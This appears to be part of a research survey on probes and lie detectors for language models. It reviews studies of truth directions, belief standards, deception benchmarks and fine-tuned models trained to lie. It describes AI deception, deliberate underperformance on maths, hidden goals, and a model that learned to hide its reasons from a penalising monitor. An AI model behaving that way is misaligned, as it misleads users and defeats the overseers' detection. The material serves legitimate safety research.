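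Jayabahu's steering results are ambiguous for a similar reason. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, steering along the direction trained only on ally trials could move the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the secret bit was 1. The direction trained on both ally and rival trials decoded the bit more accurately, but steering along it moved the rate only between 37% and 52%. However, when the bit is 1, pushing the model towards answering "1" also raises the rate of truthful answers. Jayabahu notes that adding the same vector in every trial can't distinguish a bias towards one answer from use of the true bit.

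### Steering harmfulness and refusal separately

A task can separate two candidate meanings if they predict different outputs on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on the two signals that Mishra and colleagues later compared in harm monitors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from just before the reply. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two had different meanings.

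Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". They expected "No" after subtracting the harmfulness direction, and also after adding the refusal direction.

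Steering along the harmfulness direction produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other, so the direction can't simply promote refusal words or agreement. A change in the model's judgement of harm explains both effects. Together, they are stronger evidence about what the direction represents than a single steering effect would be.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to respond. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that express refusal.

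The separation also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly orthogonal at layer 27. Steering along one direction at layer 12 would therefore also move activations along the other. The researchers found a similar structure in five model families.

Even the harmfulness direction might represent something narrower or broader than harm, such as whether a topic is alarming. Both of Zhao and colleagues' tasks would probably give the same results in that case. A further test could use harmless requests with alarming words, like those in XSTest, with separate questions about whether the topic sounds dangerous and whether answering would cause harm.

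### A pattern that would identify truth

A similar set of tasks could test a supposed truth direction. Suppose a researcher adds the direction at the end of a statement and then asks the model about that statement. The table shows which answer should become more likely under three interpretations of the direction. In the last column, the researcher tells the model to write K for yes and L for no.

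| What the direction represents | "Is it true?" | "Is it false?" | "Is it true?", told to answer wrongly | "Is it true?", answer in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The statement is true | Yes | No | No | K |
| The expected answer is yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | K |
| The word "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change |

A standard steering experiment covers only the first column, where all three interpretations predict the same result. In the other columns, the model has to combine the truth of the statement with the question or instruction, so the researcher has to intervene before it does. Repeating the intervention with random directions that have an equally large effect on neutral text would show how much of the pattern could arise by chance.

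The table can't separate truth from a property that the model uses as a sign of truth, such as likelihood or common belief. To test for common belief, a researcher could ask the model whether a popular misconception is true and whether most people believe it. Intervening on a truth direction should mainly change the first answer, and intervening on a common-belief direction should mainly change the second.

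## Whether the labels match what the model believes

Transfer tests, conflict test sets and counterfactual edits all check a probe's scores against labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so a label of "lie" is correct only if the model holds that belief. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex.

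Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers infer them from its other answers. Goyal and colleagues, for example, count a wrong answer as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model otherwise answers the question correctly. This assumes that the model's usual answer expresses a belief, and that the model still holds that belief when told to deceive.

### What would count as a belief

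Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that truth probes failed on negated statements, doubted that better data would fully solve the problem. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, they point out that training a probe requires statements that people can label without dispute. This excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices", although a probe would be most useful for disputed claims like these. The remaining statements are mostly also commonly believed and easy to verify, the same ambiguity that Marks and Tegmark acknowledged in their data. Researchers can separate truth from some of the properties that accompany it, as they did by adding negations, but they can't separate it from all of them without using statements they can't label.

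Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. Some critics hold that a system built to predict the next word can't have beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking truth might similarly help a model predict text.

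The same two philosophers later proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like (Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, and a rephrased statement gets the same one.
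- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects.
- Use: the state affects the model's output in the way a belief would.

Transfer between topics is evidence of uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way across topics. Testing a probe on negated statements checks coherence, and steering checks whether the model uses the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. For example, a probe that detects "most Westerners believe this" could be accurate on settled facts and coherent. Use is hard to test because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but produce very different outputs. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth differently in different topics, in a way no single probe can read.

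The accuracy standard is incomplete because a model's beliefs can be false. If all of its beliefs are correct, the labels "true" and "believed by the model" apply to the same statements, which is another case of Jayabahu's perfect aliasing. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong would separate the two labels. For instance, Cheang and colleagues' probes barely distinguished correct answers from errors about familiar subjects. That is a poor result for a truth probe, but if the model believed its errors, a belief probe should also fail to distinguish them.

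### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of deception that they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. For example, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without knowing what its owner believes.

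The same ambiguity arises with models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have just learned to write that way. To tell which, researchers need to change what the model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes too.

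Role-play is another reason to doubt the labels, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying, just as an actor speaking false lines isn't lying to the audience. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as in a short story. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

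A prompt can also change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest answer. The convincing game in Liars' Bench, which inspired this experiment, may contain similar cases.

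Labels can also be wrong because the benchmark's official answer is wrong. *Did you lie?* reports an audit of the benchmark's harm-pressure choice set for Llama-3.3-70B, in which another model disputed the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies. If none of those replies were real lies, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83. The actual effect is uncertain because the checking model also makes mistakes, and because a model that believes a wrong official answer can still lie by contradicting it.

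Smith and colleagues explain why these doubts are harder to settle for models than for animals. They attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so observers can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. Agents that use tools may provide better evidence, since their actions can contradict what they say.

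A probe could fail to transfer even if every label is correct, because the model may have no internal feature for the probe to detect. For example, a chess program may often make a certain kind of attack without any internal feature that stands for that attack, because it finds each instance through a separate search. Deception in models may work the same way.

### Whose view a probe recovers

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find a model's knowledge without truth labels. Researchers give the model two versions of each question, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They then train a probe p to minimise, over all the questions,

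[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize this objective without tracking knowledge. If h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question mentions a fruit, then a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

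In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla was given film reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS and two other unsupervised methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the final text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and when the final text was about a company, nearly half of them still predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given.

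Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models represent many people's beliefs, because this helps predict what those people write. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the film reviews, which is that the probe may have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word in the answer. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the model's activations did contain the right answers. But training on correct labels prevents a probe from learning Alice's view only if the training data include cases where she is wrong.

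A truth probe trained on labelled statements still depends on how researchers classify statements that are neither true nor false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with two kinds of such statements. Some came from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

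The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled one kind of neither-true-nor-false statement as true, retrained the probe, and measured the fraction of previously accepted true statements that it now rejected. In a second experiment, they put 100 neither-true-nor-false statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. Statements with invented names generally caused more reversals than fictional statements, especially in the second experiment, where models often reversed more than half of their earlier "true" judgements.

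Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so a reversal in the first experiment shows only that the probe's boundary depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. The second experiment does change the model's answers. But a model that has just been given 100 meaningless claims might interpret the question differently without changing what it believes about where a real city is.

Context also changes the direction that probes use to separate true from false statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared this direction with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the vector's direction and length more than context that agreed with it did.

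*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes affected the topics under discussion, while representations of unrelated general knowledge mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

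Whether such a reversal is an error depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. A belief probe should reverse if the conversation has persuaded the model, but a probe for what the model normally believes should not reverse if the model is only playing along. A researcher has to decide whether a reversal counts as correct before labelling the data.

### Default belief

In their persona experiments, Von Klinski and colleagues defined a lie as any answer that contradicted the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this belief, they sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and discarded questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. They chose this definition because a user who reads a falsehood may be misled whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

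This definition is clear and easy to check, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of lying. *Did you lie?* requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. If a model playing a flat-earther temporarily believes that the Earth is flat, it is lying when it says so by the first definition but not by the second. A probe that follows the character's view would be wrong by the first definition and right by the second, so some of the inversions under persona prompts may reflect a disagreement about what the probe should detect. Also, because the dataset excludes questions that the assistant gets wrong, the assistant's default beliefs always match the facts in it, and the probe that did best on it could be tracking either.

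### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues instead looked for evidence that a model holds a belief while denying it. They trained 13 models to lie, using seven hidden behaviours and two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. In one behaviour, the model assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English and denies doing so.

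For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the base model's reasoning and replies under that prompt, and had another model edit them slightly. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited text. When testing lie detectors, they kept only examples where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

Since this reasoning was part of the training data, a model might have learned to write it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't ask about it. For example, a model that assumed the user was a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The gender models showed the trained assumption in 60% of such tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one.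 On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on these models and on base models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
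| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained models' replies equally well, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 comes from their thresholds. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. They also found an apparent error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' published code set its threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%.

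The probes' accuracy seems to have dropped for different reasons. The instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5 even when the gender lies came from a prompt instead of training, so it handles this kind of lie badly either way. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning did better than all three, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected examples where the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They call the problem circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any test set built this way leaves out lies that nobody knows how to verify.

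### Whether trained liars can stand in for real ones

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) gives an early argument for using fine-tuned models. Its models also lied when asked questions outside their fine-tuning data, and their false answers were plausible. For example, when asked who developed Windows 95, they named the wrong company rather than something unrelated. The paper infers that the models had learned to lie and had not simply lost their knowledge.

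That inference seems right about knowledge, since a model needs some knowledge to choose a plausible wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the model represents its answer as a lie. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning shapes behaviour, so it may give the model a general habit of answering wrongly. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to lie and found limited evidence of real hidden beliefs in most of them. Many of these models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which also gives unreliable answers about itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours, Llama without any special training falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

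The 13 verified models are better stand-ins, but they still learned to lie by imitating a model that was following a prompt. A model that began lying because training happened to reward it might represent its lies differently. The 13 models also weren't trained to evade the detectors. The probes' low scores on these models are good evidence that current probes miss some lies, though high scores would have been weaker evidence that probes catch the lies that matter most.

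More capable models don't remove this uncertainty. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But the tests covered only prompted lies, so they don't show whether detection of trained or spontaneous lies also improves.

### When a useful signal is enough

A monitor may not need to measure belief, an idea Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour can still help an auditor decide where to look, and developers ultimately want to prevent harmful actions, whatever the model believes. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it, and a perfect lie detector would not catch that. For such a monitor, researchers can label behaviour instead of belief, which is much easier.

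The reply works for monitors that flag cases for further checks, provided the signal is stable. The reversals during conversations and the misplaced thresholds show that developers have to test for stability in the setting where they will use the monitor.

It gives up what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope" of supporting claims such as "this model almost certainly doesn't believe it has a hidden goal". Support for such a claim depends on how much an unflagged denial lowers the probability that the model is lying about a hidden goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and lies about it, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest denials. If the detector misses 40% of such lies, an unflagged denial lowers the chance to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.81), or about 5%. If it misses 90% of them, the chance stays at 10%, so an unflagged denial gives the auditor no evidence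 either way. The auditor can't tell which of these cases applies from a miss rate measured on other kinds of lies.

An alarm is also harder to interpret under the weak hope. A harmful action may be a mistake unlikely to happen again, or part of a plan the model will pursue in other conversations. Evidence that the model knew what it was doing would help distinguish the two, but a signal that merely accompanies misbehaviour could appear in both cases.
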